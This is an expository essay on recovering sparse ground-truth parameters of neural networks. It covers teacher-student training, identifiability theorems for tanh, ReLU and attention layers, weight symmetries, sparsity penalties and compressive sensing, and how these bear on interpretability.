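# Recovering sparse ground-truth parameters as a route to interpretable neural networks

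## The question and the argument behind it

Parameter recovery means working out the numbers inside a system from examples of what the system does. For a neural network, these numbers are its weights and biases, and the examples are pairs of inputs and outputs. A network can reproduce such examples very well while containing nothing that resembles the process that generated them, which is part of what makes trained networks hard to understand. One hope is that a network would be easier to understand if that process had few non-zero parameters and training recovered exactly those parameters, rather than others that give similar outputs. The network would then also describe the process, perhaps briefly enough for a person to read.

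### Networks, losses and gradient descent

A multi-layer perceptron, the plainest kind of neural network, passes a list of numbers x through a series of layers. Each layer computes

σ(Wx + b)

and the result becomes the input of the next layer. W is a table of weights, which set how strongly each incoming number counts towards each outgoing one. The biases b are constants that shift the totals. The activation function σ then acts on each total separately, and one such total with its activation is a neuron. A common choice is ReLU(s) = max(s, 0), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone; another is tanh, a smooth curve that rises from −1 to 1. Without an activation function, any stack of layers would amount to a single linear function, as Peyré (2025), in *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence*, points out. The last layer usually omits σ.

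Training adjusts the weights and biases, together written θ, until the outputs f(xᵢ; θ) lie close to the targets yᵢ. The loss measures how far off they are, typically as a sum of squared errors:

E(θ) = Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ; θ))²

Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps, θ ← θ − τ∇E(θ), where τ is the step size and the gradient ∇E(θ) is the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter increases. If f depends linearly on θ, the loss is shaped like a bowl and mathematicians understand the descent well. The loss of a deep network has a more complicated shape, and Peyré describes its analysis as still largely unresolved. The loss depends only on the network's outputs and the targets, so two networks with the same outputs on the training inputs have the same loss, even if they differ internally.

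### Why a good fit reveals little

Peyré recounts a classical result by Cybenko that networks with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes, given enough neurons. Barron later showed that, for functions that are regular enough in a certain sense, some network with n neurons has an error of order 1/√n. A large enough network should therefore be able to fit data closely almost regardless of where the data came from, so a close fit is only weak evidence about their source.

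For example, suppose the process is y = 2·ReLU(x) and every example in the data has a positive x, such as (0.5, 1) or (3, 6). A linear unit, y = 2x, fits all of them with zero loss, but at x = −1 the process gives 0 and the linear unit gives −2. More data of the same kind will not help, since the two functions agree at every positive x. Other functions also fit the data perfectly. For any positive c, 2·ReLU(x + c) − 2c equals 2x everywhere above −c.

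That last impostor contains a ReLU, but its kink, the point where it switches on, lies outside the data. *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues, 2026) calls such units "linear neurons" and lists them among the ways training can end badly. In the cases it classifies, the failure is visible because some loss remains. The example above has no remaining loss, because all the data lie on one side of the process's own kink.

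Larger networks show a comparable variety. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small language model, that differed only in their random seed. All ten models could complete a sentence with the right one of two names 91 to 99% of the time. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) that carried the answer. They replaced the outputs of some heads with those from a second prompt that called for the other name, and checked whether the model switched to that name on more than 90% of prompts. Two runs needed only one head, four needed two and three needed three. In the remaining run, the smallest set they found had five.

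Nobody knows the "true" mechanism for that task, and the ten models have similar accuracy but do not compute the same function. The runs therefore show that mechanisms vary at roughly constant performance, but not that any of them is wrong. He and colleagues also built two networks that respond to inputs with exactly the same probabilities at a chosen delay. One is recurrent, meaning that its units feed back into one another, and the other is a simple chain of units. Trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay cannot distinguish the two, however many are run. Recording a single interior unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

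### Teachers, students and sparsity

To judge whether training has found the right mechanism, a researcher has to know the right mechanism already. The usual device is a pair of networks. The experimenter fixes the weights of a teacher network and uses it to label inputs, then trains a student network on the labelled examples. Sandbrink and colleagues write the teacher's labels, for one hidden layer, as

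y* = a*·σ(W*x + b*) + c*

where a* holds the weights that combine the hidden neurons into one output and c* is a final bias. The starred quantities are the ground-truth parameters, and the student has its own unstarred versions of each. If the student has the same architecture as the teacher, at least one perfect solution is sure to exist, namely a copy of the teacher's weights; *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point* (2025) adopts equal architectures for this reason. Often the student is overparameterised, which *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) defines as having more hidden neurons than the teacher. It can then express everything the teacher can, and more besides.

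A student network is a functional approximation of its teacher if its outputs are close to the teacher's on the inputs of interest, whatever its weights. Parameter recovery can look the same from outside, but it also requires the student to end up with the teacher's weights, apart from symmetries. A symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the function exactly the same. Examples are renumbering the neurons in a layer and replacing 2·ReLU(x) with 1·ReLU(2x), which doubles the inner weight and halves the outer one. Such a change would not give the network a different mechanism. The linear unit in the earlier example, however, does differ from the process it imitates, and no symmetry connects the two.

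A network is sparse if few of its parameters are non-zero. The number of non-zero parameters is the ℓ0 count, and a training procedure can favour sparse solutions by adding a multiple of this count to the loss. Sparsity is appealing partly for practical reasons, since large networks often contain much smaller ones that do nearly the same job, sometimes with only a tenth of the original parameters, according to *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025). This shows that sparse approximations exist, but not that they match whatever produced the data.

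Sparsity's other attraction is that it leaves fewer parameters for a person to interpret. Interpretability is the effort to understand what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a behavioural approach, which treats the model as a black box and studies its inputs and outputs, from a mechanistic one, which examines the activations and parameters that produce those outputs. They consider the mechanistic approach most necessary where testing is not enough, such as when verifying that a model lacks some capability or supporting a guarantee about untested inputs. Their survey describes sparsity as a structural constraint that makes a model easier to take apart without deciding in advance which human concepts it must use. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) relies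 on the same property, because circuits (the parts of a network that carry out a given behaviour) are smaller and easier to inspect when most weights are zero.

A readable model can still be wrong, though. The unit y = 2x is about as readable as a model can be, but someone who correctly predicts its output at x = −1 will still be wrong about the process that generated the data.

### Where the question comes from

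The link between recovery and interpretability appears in Barth and von Petersenn (2025), in *Probabilistic and nonlinear compressive sensing*. Compressive sensing is the recovery of a sparse signal from few measurements, and a large part of the paper presents a fast method for the linear case. The rest asks how much of the theory carries over to neural networks. Barth and von Petersenn let a teacher generate data and train a student to minimise

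λ·ℓ0(θ) + loss,

where λ sets the price of each non-zero parameter. For a sense of scale, one of their teachers has 72 weights and biases and its student has 751, so an exact copy of the teacher inside the student would leave about nine tenths of the student's parameters at zero.

They state conditions under which a network's function determines its weights up to symmetries. They then remark that work in this controlled setting might inform methods for building interpretable networks, if optimisation recovers the ground-truth parameters "rather than an arbitrary functional approximation". Their own small experiments went against that condition. The remark is better read as a reason to study recovery than as a claim that recovery makes networks interpretable.

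Most of the other relevant work has different aims. Sandbrink and colleagues study why some teachers are harder to learn from than others. *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* is motivated by the computation and storage that large models require. *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks* (2026) is a statistics paper that gives conditions under which a penalised fit will, with high probability, select the important variables and a sub-network of minimal size. Other research aims to make networks readable without relying on a known teacher. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the architecture behind current language models, with most weights forced to zero, and found that the remaining weights formed compact, readable circuits for specific behaviours. *Individual Parameters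 in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines whether single weights in such models have explanations of their own. Anyone who wants a full argument from data to readable, correct weights has to assemble it from these separate works.

### The six premises

Put together, the argument needs the following.

1. The function that a network computes fixes its parameters, up to symmetries.
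2. Sparsity singles out the true parameters from a finite amount of data.
3. Nearly right outputs imply nearly right parameters.
4. Training reaches the true parameters.
5. Data that no network generated also have a sparse mechanism, and a network can express it.
6. A person can read the recovered parameters.

Premises 1 to 4 concern recovery where a teacher exists. Premise 5 extends the result to real-world data, and premise 6 links recovering a network to understanding it. If any premise is false in some setting, this route to interpretability fails there. Other routes may still work, since a network could be readable without matching any ground-truth parameters.

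If the function does not determine the parameters (premise 1), the project fails regardless of the data or training method. A student network could match its teacher on every input and still have different weights. For example, the network ReLU(x − t) − ReLU(t − x) + t has two hidden neurons and equals x for every input x, whatever the value of t. Even perfect knowledge of its outputs would not reveal t, which is where both neurons have their kinks.

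Premise 2 is needed because a finite sample may not determine the weights, even if the complete function would. The proposal is to choose the sparsest network that fits the sample, but the small example shows how this can go wrong. Written as a network, 2·ReLU(x) has two non-zero weights, an inner 1 and an outer 2, while the linear unit y = 2x has only one. Both fit positive data perfectly, so a preference for fewer parameters selects the wrong mechanism. If the student may use only networks with a ReLU in the hidden layer, the same preference favors the correct form, which needs two non-zero parameters, over 2·ReLU(x + 5) − 10, which needs four. Whether the sparsest fit is the true one therefore depends on the candidate networks as well as the data. A weaker version of the premise requires only support recovery, which means finding which parameters are non-zero but not necessarily their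 values.

So far the fit has been exact. Training on real data generally leaves some error, because of noise or because someone stops the run, and premise 3 would make a small error informative. Without it, the loss can be low even when the weights are far from the true ones. Suppose, in the same example, that one input in a million is negative, and that the negative inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0. The linear unit's average squared error is then about 0.0000013, which most people would accept as a near-perfect fit, even though the unit is wrong about every negative input.

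Premise 4 concerns whether gradient descent finds the true parameters. It could fail to find them even if they are the unique best solution and every good approximation is close to them. Sandbrink and colleagues define the learnability of a teacher as the probability that a student reaches zero loss from a random start. They estimate it by training many students and counting those whose loss falls below 10⁻¹⁸. Reaching zero loss implies recovery only if the function and the data also determine the weights. If premise 4 is false, a proof that the best solution is the right one is still correct, but it is of little use to someone who has to train a network.

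When the data come from a teacher, the experimenter has planted the ground truth and knows that it is a network. There is no such guarantee for measurements from physics or for text. Premise 5 fails if the data have no sparse mechanism at all, or if the mechanism is sparse only when written in other terms and a network needs a great many neurons to imitate it. Periodic functions are a simple example of the second case. The formula y = sin(x) is very short, but Sandbrink and colleagues note that networks with the common activation functions, none of which is periodic, need many neurons to approximate such functions. The weights of a ReLU network that approximates a sine wave over some interval do not correspond to anything in the formula. Where premise 5 is false, there are no ground-truth weights to recover, and we could infer little about such data from success with planted teachers.

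Finally, people have to be able to understand the result. Barez and colleagues define a concept so that it need not have a natural human description, and they cite recent work suggesting that some of what networks compute may be hard to describe faithfully in ordinary language. If so, people might not understand a student network even if its weights were exactly right.

A network may also have too many valid explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, the logical function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They searched its sub-networks exhaustively and found many that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For a given sub-network, they also found several incompatible ways to assign logic gates to the neurons, all equally valid by the field's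 criteria. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether this is a defect, since an explanation that predicts the network's behaviour, or allows someone to control it, may be good enough without being the only one. Premise 6 depends heavily on whether an explanation must be unique. If it must, knowing every weight in a network with six hidden neurons was not enough to determine what it was doing.

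## When two sets of weights are the same network

Premise 1 allows for symmetries, so testing it requires knowing which changes to the weights leave the network's function unchanged. Three such changes are easy to find. It is harder to show that these are the only ones, and some kinds of network have more.

### Renumbering, sign flips and rescaling

Take a network with one input and two tanh neurons:

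f(x) = 3·tanh(2x + 1) − 2·tanh(x − 4)

Each neuron has an incoming weight, a bias and an outgoing weight, so we can write the network as two triples, (2, 1, 3) and (1, −4, −2). Swapping the triples only changes the order of the terms in a sum, so the function stays the same. In a deeper network, swapping two neurons also means swapping the matching weights in the next layer, but the function still doesn't change. A layer of d neurons has d! orderings, which is 120 for five neurons.

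Because tanh(−s) = −tanh(s), the first term also equals −3·tanh(−2x − 1). Replacing the triple (2, 1, 3) with (−2, −1, −3) therefore leaves the network unchanged, and each neuron's signs can be flipped independently. With five neurons, the 120 orderings and 32 sign choices give 120 × 32 = 3,840 equivalent settings.

ReLU neurons have no such sign flip, but the rescaling that turned 2·ReLU(x) into ReLU(2x) also works with a bias, so 4·ReLU(3x + 6) and 12·ReLU(x + 2) are the same function. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general rule that, for any α > 0, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the network's function unchanged. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts one free positive factor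 for every hidden neuron, in addition to the d! orderings. The equivalent settings of a ReLU network therefore form a continuum, unlike the 3,840 isolated settings above.

None of these changes turns a zero into a non-zero number or the reverse, so the ℓ0 count is the same for all equivalent settings. An ℓ1 penalty depends on the scale. It is 13 for 4·ReLU(3x + 6), 15 for 12·ReLU(x + 2) and 12 for 6·ReLU(2x + 4), which is the lowest value possible for this function. The penalty therefore selects a scale regardless of the teacher's, but this does no harm if rescaled neurons count as the same neuron.

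### A normal form

Comparing raw weights would be misleading. Suppose the teacher is the network above and a student ends training with (1, −4, −2) and (−2, −1, −3). The two lists of six numbers are 8.4 apart in ordinary Euclidean distance, yet the networks are identical. Barth and von Petersenn deal with this by converting both networks to a normal form:

1. Find every neuron with a negative bias and flip the signs of its bias and of all its incoming and outgoing weights.
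2. Sort the neurons in each layer by the size of their biases.
3. If two biases are equal, sort those neurons by the magnitude of their first incoming weight, and so on.

For the student, the first step gives (−1, 4, 2) and (2, 1, 3), and sorting puts (2, 1, 3) first. The teacher's second neuron has a negative bias, so it becomes (−1, 4, 2), and the teacher ends up with the same list.

The procedure is less suited to networks that are only nearly equal. If a teacher's neuron is (2, 0.01, 3) and the student has learned (2, −0.01, 3), the normal form turns the student's neuron into (−2, 0.01, −3), so a tiny error in the bias looks like a large error in both weights. A small error can also swap the order of two neurons with close biases, so that each is compared with the wrong neuron. Both effects can distort any distance between teacher and student measured after normalisation.

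If a bias is exactly zero, flipping the signs leaves it at zero, so the rule about negative biases does not determine which sign to use. The procedure would then need another rule, such as making the first non-zero incoming weight positive.

### What the tanh theorems establish

Sussmann settled the matter for one hidden layer of tanh neurons in 1992. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, restates the result for a network with one input. Such a network is reducible if it has any of the following:

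- a neuron whose outgoing weight is zero;
- a neuron whose incoming weight is zero, so that its output is constant;
- two neurons with the same incoming weight and the same bias;
- two neurons whose incoming weights and biases are exact opposites.

Sussmann proved that a network is reducible exactly when a network with fewer hidden neurons could replace it. If two irreducible networks compute the same function, renumbering the hidden neurons and flipping signs turns one into the other. Premise 1 is therefore true of every irreducible network with this architecture.

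In 1993, Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, extended the result to any number of layers. Under their conditions, complete knowledge of the output determines the number of layers, the number of neurons in each and all the weights and biases, up to the same two symmetries. They require that:

1. every weight and bias is non-zero;
2. no two biases in a layer have the same absolute value;
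3. the ratio of two weights that leave the same neuron is not a fraction p/q with whole numbers p and q, where q runs from 1 to 100·D² and D is the number of neurons in the receiving layer.

For a receiving layer of five neurons, q ranges up to 2,500. A ratio of 1.5 is not allowed, but √2 is. Weights drawn at random from a continuous range satisfy all three conditions with probability one. Barth and von Petersenn restate the conditions, but their indexing makes the ratio condition compare weights entering a neuron instead of weights leaving one.

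The proof shows where the ratio condition comes from. Fefferman and Markel let the input t be a complex number. The function tanh(wt + θ) then becomes infinite at a ladder of evenly spaced points, called poles:

t = ((m + ½)πi − θ)/w, for every whole number m

For w = 2 and θ = 1, the poles are π/2 apart and all have real part −½. The spacing gives the size of w and the real part gives θ/w, so this ladder of poles determines the neuron, except that the signs of w and θ could both be flipped. In deeper layers, new poles cluster around the poles of the previous layer, and the number of such levels gives the depth. The method can fail if ladders overlap. For example, a ladder at the odd numbers and another at the even numbers together look like one ladder at all the whole numbers. The ratio condition limits such overlaps.

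*Reconstructing a neural net from its output* (Fefferman, 1994) contains the full proof. The 1993 paper had invited others to replace its conditions with minimal ones. Replacing them is important for sparse networks because the first condition rules out every network with a missing connection.

Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020), in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, found the minimal conditions for tanh. They describe a network as a graph in which a zero weight is an absent connection. The conditions are that every neuron leads to an output and that no two neurons have the same inputs with weights and biases that are equal or exactly opposite. Any two such networks that compute the same function differ only by renumbering and sign flips. Zero biases and awkward ratios no longer matter. Premise 1 therefore holds for sparse tanh networks too, provided they contain no redundant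 neurons and the function is known exactly on all inputs.

### From a unique function to a unique optimum

Barth and von Petersenn use the 1993 theorem to connect recovery with training. They argue in Proposition 4 that, in the limit of infinite data, a student that minimises the loss over ℱ (the set of networks satisfying the three conditions) equals the teacher up to symmetries. Proposition 6 extends the claim to a loss with an ℓ0 penalty.

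For Proposition 4 they draw inputs uniformly from a finite set, because a computer can represent only finitely many numbers. With enough draws, every possible input appears in the data. The teacher has zero loss, so the best student must too, which means it agrees with the teacher on every input in the set. The theorem then implies that the student and teacher have equal weights.

Proposition 6 needs one more step. The loss is a sum over examples, so an error on any input adds to it every time that input appears. The penalty on the teacher stays the same regardless of the amount of data. With enough data, an imperfect student must therefore have a higher combined loss and penalty than the teacher, which leaves only students with zero loss as candidates.

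#### Zero weights

No network in ℱ has a zero weight, so for a fixed architecture the ℓ0 count is the same throughout ℱ, and adding it to the loss cannot change which network in ℱ has the lowest loss. Barth and von Petersenn's 751-parameter student would have a count of 751 at every point the proposition covers, and pruning even one weight would take it outside ℱ.

By the theorem, the function of a network in ℱ determines its architecture as well as its weights, so an overparameterised student in ℱ cannot compute the teacher's function on all inputs. The propositions therefore cover only a student with the teacher's own architecture and no zeros, which is not the case that motivates compression. Vlačić and Bölcskei's theorem is the better starting point because it allows missing connections.

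#### A finite set of inputs

The proof of Proposition 4 shows that student and teacher agree on a finite set, but the 1993 theorem requires them to agree as functions. For example, suppose the only possible inputs are 0 and 1, and the teacher is 2·tanh(x + 1). The student 3·tanh(0.203x + 0.560) gives the same two outputs, about 1.523 and 1.928, but at x = 10 the teacher gives 2.00 and the student 2.97. Even infinitely many samples of the inputs 0 and 1 would not distinguish the two networks.

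Vlačić and Bölcskei point out that a finite sample can only increase the number of networks that fit. A realistic set of floating-point inputs contains far more than two points and may well be enough to determine a small network, but that would require a separate proof.

The argument works if we assume instead that the inputs come from a continuous range and fill it ever more densely. A student with zero loss on all of them then matches the teacher throughout that range. Tanh networks are analytic functions, and two analytic functions that agree throughout a range agree everywhere, so the identifiability theorem applies.

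#### What the penalty contributes

The proof of Proposition 6 requires the penalty only to be nonnegative and finite for the teacher. The same proof would hold for a penalty on the number of *zero* weights, which would reward dense networks. The data determine the result because their contribution grows without limit and the penalty does not.

How much data that takes depends on the size of the error. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely inputs and a student has a squared error of 0.0001 on only one of them. Its expected total loss after n examples is n/10,000,000. If the penalty is 1 per non-zero parameter, the loss exceeds the penalty for 751 parameters only when n passes 7.51 billion.

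The result would also be different if zeros were allowed and the loss were an average. Suppose a teacher contains the small term 0.01·tanh(5x + 1). Deleting this term from an otherwise perfect student raises the average squared error by at most 0.0001. With a penalty of 0.001 per parameter, removing the term's three parameters lowers the total penalty by 0.003, so the best student lacks a neuron that the teacher has, however many examples there are. With a summed loss, the added error grows with the number of examples and eventually exceeds the reduction in penalty.

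Propositions 4 and 6 thus support only the claim that, with unlimited data, a student of the right size has no better optimum than the teacher. They provide no evidence that sparsity helps to find that optimum.

### Duplicated neurons

A student with spare neurons has many more ways to be exactly right. Let the teacher be 3·tanh(2x + 1) and let the student have two hidden neurons. If both have incoming weight 2 and bias 1, the student computes

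a₁·tanh(2x + 1) + a₂·tanh(2x + 1)

This equals the teacher whenever a₁ + a₂ = 3. The split can be 1 and 2, 1.5 and 1.5, or 100 and −97. The solutions form a line, and apart from swapping a₁ and a₂, no renumbering or sign flip turns one split into another.

Spare neurons can also have no net effect on the output. A neuron with an outgoing weight of zero contributes nothing, whatever its incoming weight and bias. One with an incoming weight of zero contributes a constant, which the output bias can cancel. Two spare neurons can also cancel each other, as in 5·tanh(7x + 3) − 5·tanh(7x + 3). Inspected alone, either of these two neurons would show a strong response to the input that has no counterpart in the teacher.

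Şimşek and colleagues describe the full set of such solutions, which they call the expansion manifold, in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021). The manifold is a union of flat pieces, all with the same loss, that arises from adding neurons to a smaller network. Farrugia-Roberts proves that for a reducible one-layer tanh network, all equivalent settings are connected, so one can move between any two of them without changing the function. If half the neurons are spare, a path of at most seven straight segments is enough.

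Reducible settings have measure zero, so weights chosen at random would almost never be reducible. But by Sussmann's theorem, when a student has more hidden neurons than an irreducible teacher, every exact solution is reducible, so successful training would lead to reducible weights.

The usual normal form also fails in these cases. Farrugia-Roberts reports that Rüger and Ossen described the same flipping and sorting procedure in 1997, and that it can give different results for equivalent networks with redundant neurons. For example, the splits (1, 2) and (1.5, 1.5) remain different however they are flipped and sorted. Before flipping and sorting, Farrugia-Roberts merges neurons with equal or opposite incoming weights and biases, moves constant outputs into the output bias and sets the spare neurons to zero. All equivalent one-layer tanh networks then have the same normal form.

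#### Whether a sparsity penalty settles the split

The teacher in this example has three non-zero parameters. A student that splits the neuron into two copies has six. If one outgoing weight becomes zero, the count falls to five, and the unused neuron's incoming weight and bias can then become zero too, which leaves three. The ℓ0 penalty is therefore lowest, among the exact solutions, when only one copy remains.

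The same reasoning works for deeper tanh networks. Merging two duplicate neurons removes one set of incoming weights without increasing the number of outgoing weights. Removing a constant neuron also lowers the count, even if its contribution must be added to the next layer's biases. The sparsest exact solution therefore has no redundancy and, by Vlačić and Bölcskei's theorem, is unique up to renumbering and sign flips. If the teacher has no redundant neurons either, that solution is the teacher. This is a stronger reason than Proposition 6 to expect sparsity to help, because here the penalty selects among networks that fit equally well.

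It concerns only which solution is best, however. A training method also needs some slope that leads there, and the common penalties differ in this respect. For the two outgoing weights alone, they come to:

| Split of the weight 3 | ℓ0 count | ℓ1 penalty | Smooth approximation to ℓ0 | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 1.55 | 4.50 |
| 2.9 and 0.1 | 2 | 3 | 1.04 | 8.42 |
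| 3 and 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.95 | 9.00 |

The ℓ0 count doesn't change until one weight reaches exactly zero, and the ℓ1 penalty doesn't change at all. A penalty on squares is lowest when the split is equal. The smooth approximation to ℓ0, which sums 1 − exp(−β|θᵢ|) over the parameters, here with β = 1, falls as the split becomes more uneven. Barth and von Petersenn use a refined version of this approximation in their network experiments, so their penalty does discourage duplicated neurons, at least once the two copies match.

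### Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks

The activation function matters more than one might expect. Vlačić and Bölcskei give the example of a clipped ReLU, ρ(s) = min(1, max(0, s)), for which

ρ(s) = ½·ρ(2s) + ½·ρ(2s − 1)

One neuron can become two different ones, and repeating the step produces infinitely many networks for the same function.

An ordinary ReLU neuron affects the shape of the function only through its kink. With several inputs, the kink is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent. In a network with one hidden layer, the kinks usually show directly in the output, and renumbering and rescaling the neurons are then the only symmetries. Exceptions include kinks that coincide and cancel, as in the two-neuron network for y = x, where both kinks can lie together at any point t.

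With a second hidden layer, a kink can disappear without any such coincidence. Consider

ReLU(ReLU(x + s) − 1 − s)

For every s ≥ −1, this equals ReLU(x − 1). The inner neuron switches on at x = −s, but for s > −1 the outer neuron is still off there, so the output does not change. Changing s neither renumbers nor rescales the neurons. The inner kink also stays hidden under small changes to the weights, so these settings are not rare.

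In *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023), Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick say that a setting of the weights has no hidden symmetries if renumbering and rescaling neurons can turn it into every other setting with the same function. In *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026), Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar study networks with two hidden layers. They show that, for typical weights and more than one input, a first-layer kink cannot move without changing the function if at least one second-layer neuron is on somewhere along it.

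Many ReLU networks are nevertheless identifiable. Phuong and Lampert (2020) proved that identifiable networks exist in architectures whose layers never widen, and Grigsby and colleagues proved the same for architectures whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input. Rolnick and Kording (2020) recovered parameters from the boundaries between the regions on which the network is linear. According to *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), their theorem shows that these boundaries determine the parameters up to renumbering and rescaling, under an assumption about the linear functions within the regions. Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2021), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, give conditions under which the function on only part of the input space is enough to identify the parameters. They add that recovery guarantees that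 a network's internal features can be interpreted. Uniqueness does mean that the features are not an arbitrary choice among equivalent ones, but premise 6 requires more.

These results show that some networks are identifiable, but they don't guarantee that a trained network will be. Gegenfurtner and colleagues stress that the amount of redundancy varies between weight settings of the same architecture. They also construct networks in which every pair of consecutive layers is identifiable but the whole network is not, so checking each pair is not enough to establish that a network is identifiable. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) adds that even when two weight settings give the same function, small changes to one can produce a wider range of new functions than small changes to the other.

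Two papers from 2026 go beyond examples and sufficient conditions. For bottleneck-shaped networks with two hidden layers, Gegenfurtner and colleagues describe all the weight settings equivalent to a typical one, and they give a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether two settings compute the same function. Zhang and Bölcskei's *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* treats networks of any depth by translating each one into a formula of many-valued logic, in which statements can be partly true. Two non-degenerate networks agree on all inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when finitely many applications of the logic's axioms turn one formula into the other. Some of the resulting symmetries span three or more layers, which never happens with tanh.

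Sparsity does not always remove this freedom. In the example above, s = 0 gives ReLU(ReLU(x) − 1) and s = −1 gives ReLU(ReLU(x − 1)). Both compute ReLU(x − 1), and both have the same number of non-zero parameters because each has one zero bias. The zero bias belongs to the inner neuron in the first network and the outer neuron in the second, so no renumbering or rescaling connects them. A teacher with s = 5 would have a higher ℓ0 penalty than either network, so minimising the penalty would not recover it. The argument that identified the sparsest tanh network with its teacher therefore does not apply to deep ReLU networks.

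### Attention layers

Transformers also contain attention layers, which replace each token's vector with a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors. The weights in that average depend on scores, which the layer computes from two tables, the queries Q and the keys K. The scores depend only on the product QKᵀ, so different tables can give the same scores. If both tables are single numbers, 2 and 3 give the same score as 6 and 1. For larger tables, replacing Q with QG and K with K(G⁻¹)ᵀ leaves the scores unchanged for any invertible matrix G.

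This freedom is greater than the rescaling of a ReLU neuron and, unlike rescaling, it can change the ℓ0 count. If Q and K are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix, they have four non-zero entries in total. Choosing G with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) leaves the scores unchanged but raises the total to six. A sparsity penalty would then select among equivalent versions of the same layer. The zeros in the selected version need not reflect how the data were generated, so the product is safer to interpret than Q and K themselves.

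In January 2026, *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* still described the identifiability of deep non-linear attention as an open problem. In October, Konda (2026) solved an important case in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*. Konda studied stacks of single-head attention layers, including those with the usual softmax weighting, without the other components of a transformer. For almost all weights, the function that the network computes determines each layer's score matrix, expressed in terms of the original inputs, and the combined effect of the tables that transform the averaged vectors. It does not determine Q and K separately.

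The proof starts with identical tokens. Averaging them changes nothing, so the output shows only the combined transformation. Konda then moves the tokens apart by a small amount ε. The first layer shifts their mean by an amount of order ε² and shrinks their differences to order ε³. The second layer receives these smaller differences, so it shifts the mean by an amount of order ε⁶, and the third by an amount of order ε¹⁸. Because the layers' effects appear at different orders of ε, one can work out the first score matrix, subtract its effect exactly and go on to the next.

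Exact subtraction is possible in a proof but difficult with measured outputs. Identifying a single softmax layer locally from derivatives at the zero input requires derivatives of order 3. Stacks of two, three and four layers require orders 7, 19 and 55, because the last layer's scores do not affect derivatives of lower order.

In some exceptional cases, more precision would also not help. If one layer's score matrix is zero, the layer gives every token the same weight, and all its outputs are equal. Later layers then average identical vectors, so their scores have no effect on the result. Konda points out that an audit of inputs and outputs could not show even whether such a later score matrix is zero. A sparsity penalty would set it to zero regardless of its value in the teacher.

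For layers with several heads, *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) reports that about 90% of the parameters are identified in some settings. It contrasts this with pruning experiments that suggest only 10 to 20% of a network's parameters are meaningful. Both figures can be right, because a parameter may affect the function enough to be identified from exact knowledge of that function, but so little that removing it hardly changes the network's accuracy.

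## How sparsity allows recovery from few data

Premise 2 has its strongest support where the outputs depend linearly on the parameters, a case for which compressive sensing theorems give explicit sample sizes. Networks are harder because a weight inside an activation function does not act linearly on the output. For one kind of ReLU network, however, the linearity can be restored.

### More unknowns than equations

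Suppose y = Fθ, where θ is a list of p unknown coefficients, y is a list of n measurements, and F is a known matrix with n rows and p columns. Each column can hold the values of one candidate function, such as x, x² or sin x, at the n measurement points. If n is smaller than p, infinitely many lists of coefficients usually fit the data exactly.

For example, take two measurements and three unknowns:

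θ₁ + θ₃ = 3

θ₂ + θ₃ = 3

Every list of the form (3 − t, 3 − t, t) is a solution, but only (0, 0, 3), where t = 3, has a single non-zero coefficient. Someone who knows that the true list has only one non-zero coefficient can therefore recover all three coefficients from two measurements.

The ℓ0 problem is to find the sparsest list that fits. With noisy data, one instead minimises

‖y − Fθ‖² + λ·ℓ0(θ)

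where ‖·‖² is the sum of squares and λ is again the price of each non-zero coefficient. Trying every possible support soon becomes impractical, since there are about 8.25 trillion ways to place 5 non-zero coefficients among 1,000. The problem is also NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every instance would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

### The ℓ1 penalty and hard thresholding

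One way to avoid the search is to replace the count with the sum of absolute values, called the ℓ1 penalty, which makes the problem convex, or bowl-shaped. This method is the Lasso. In the example, the sum is 2|3 − t| + |t|, which reaches its minimum of 3 at t = 3, so the ℓ1 penalty selects the sparse solution. Penalizing the sum of squares instead would select t = 2, which gives (1, 1, 2), with no zeros.

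This success depends on F. If θ₃ entered both equations with a factor of 0.4, the sparse solution would be (0, 0, 7.5). Its entries sum to 7.5, while those of (3, 3, 0) sum to 6, so the ℓ1 penalty would select the wrong support.

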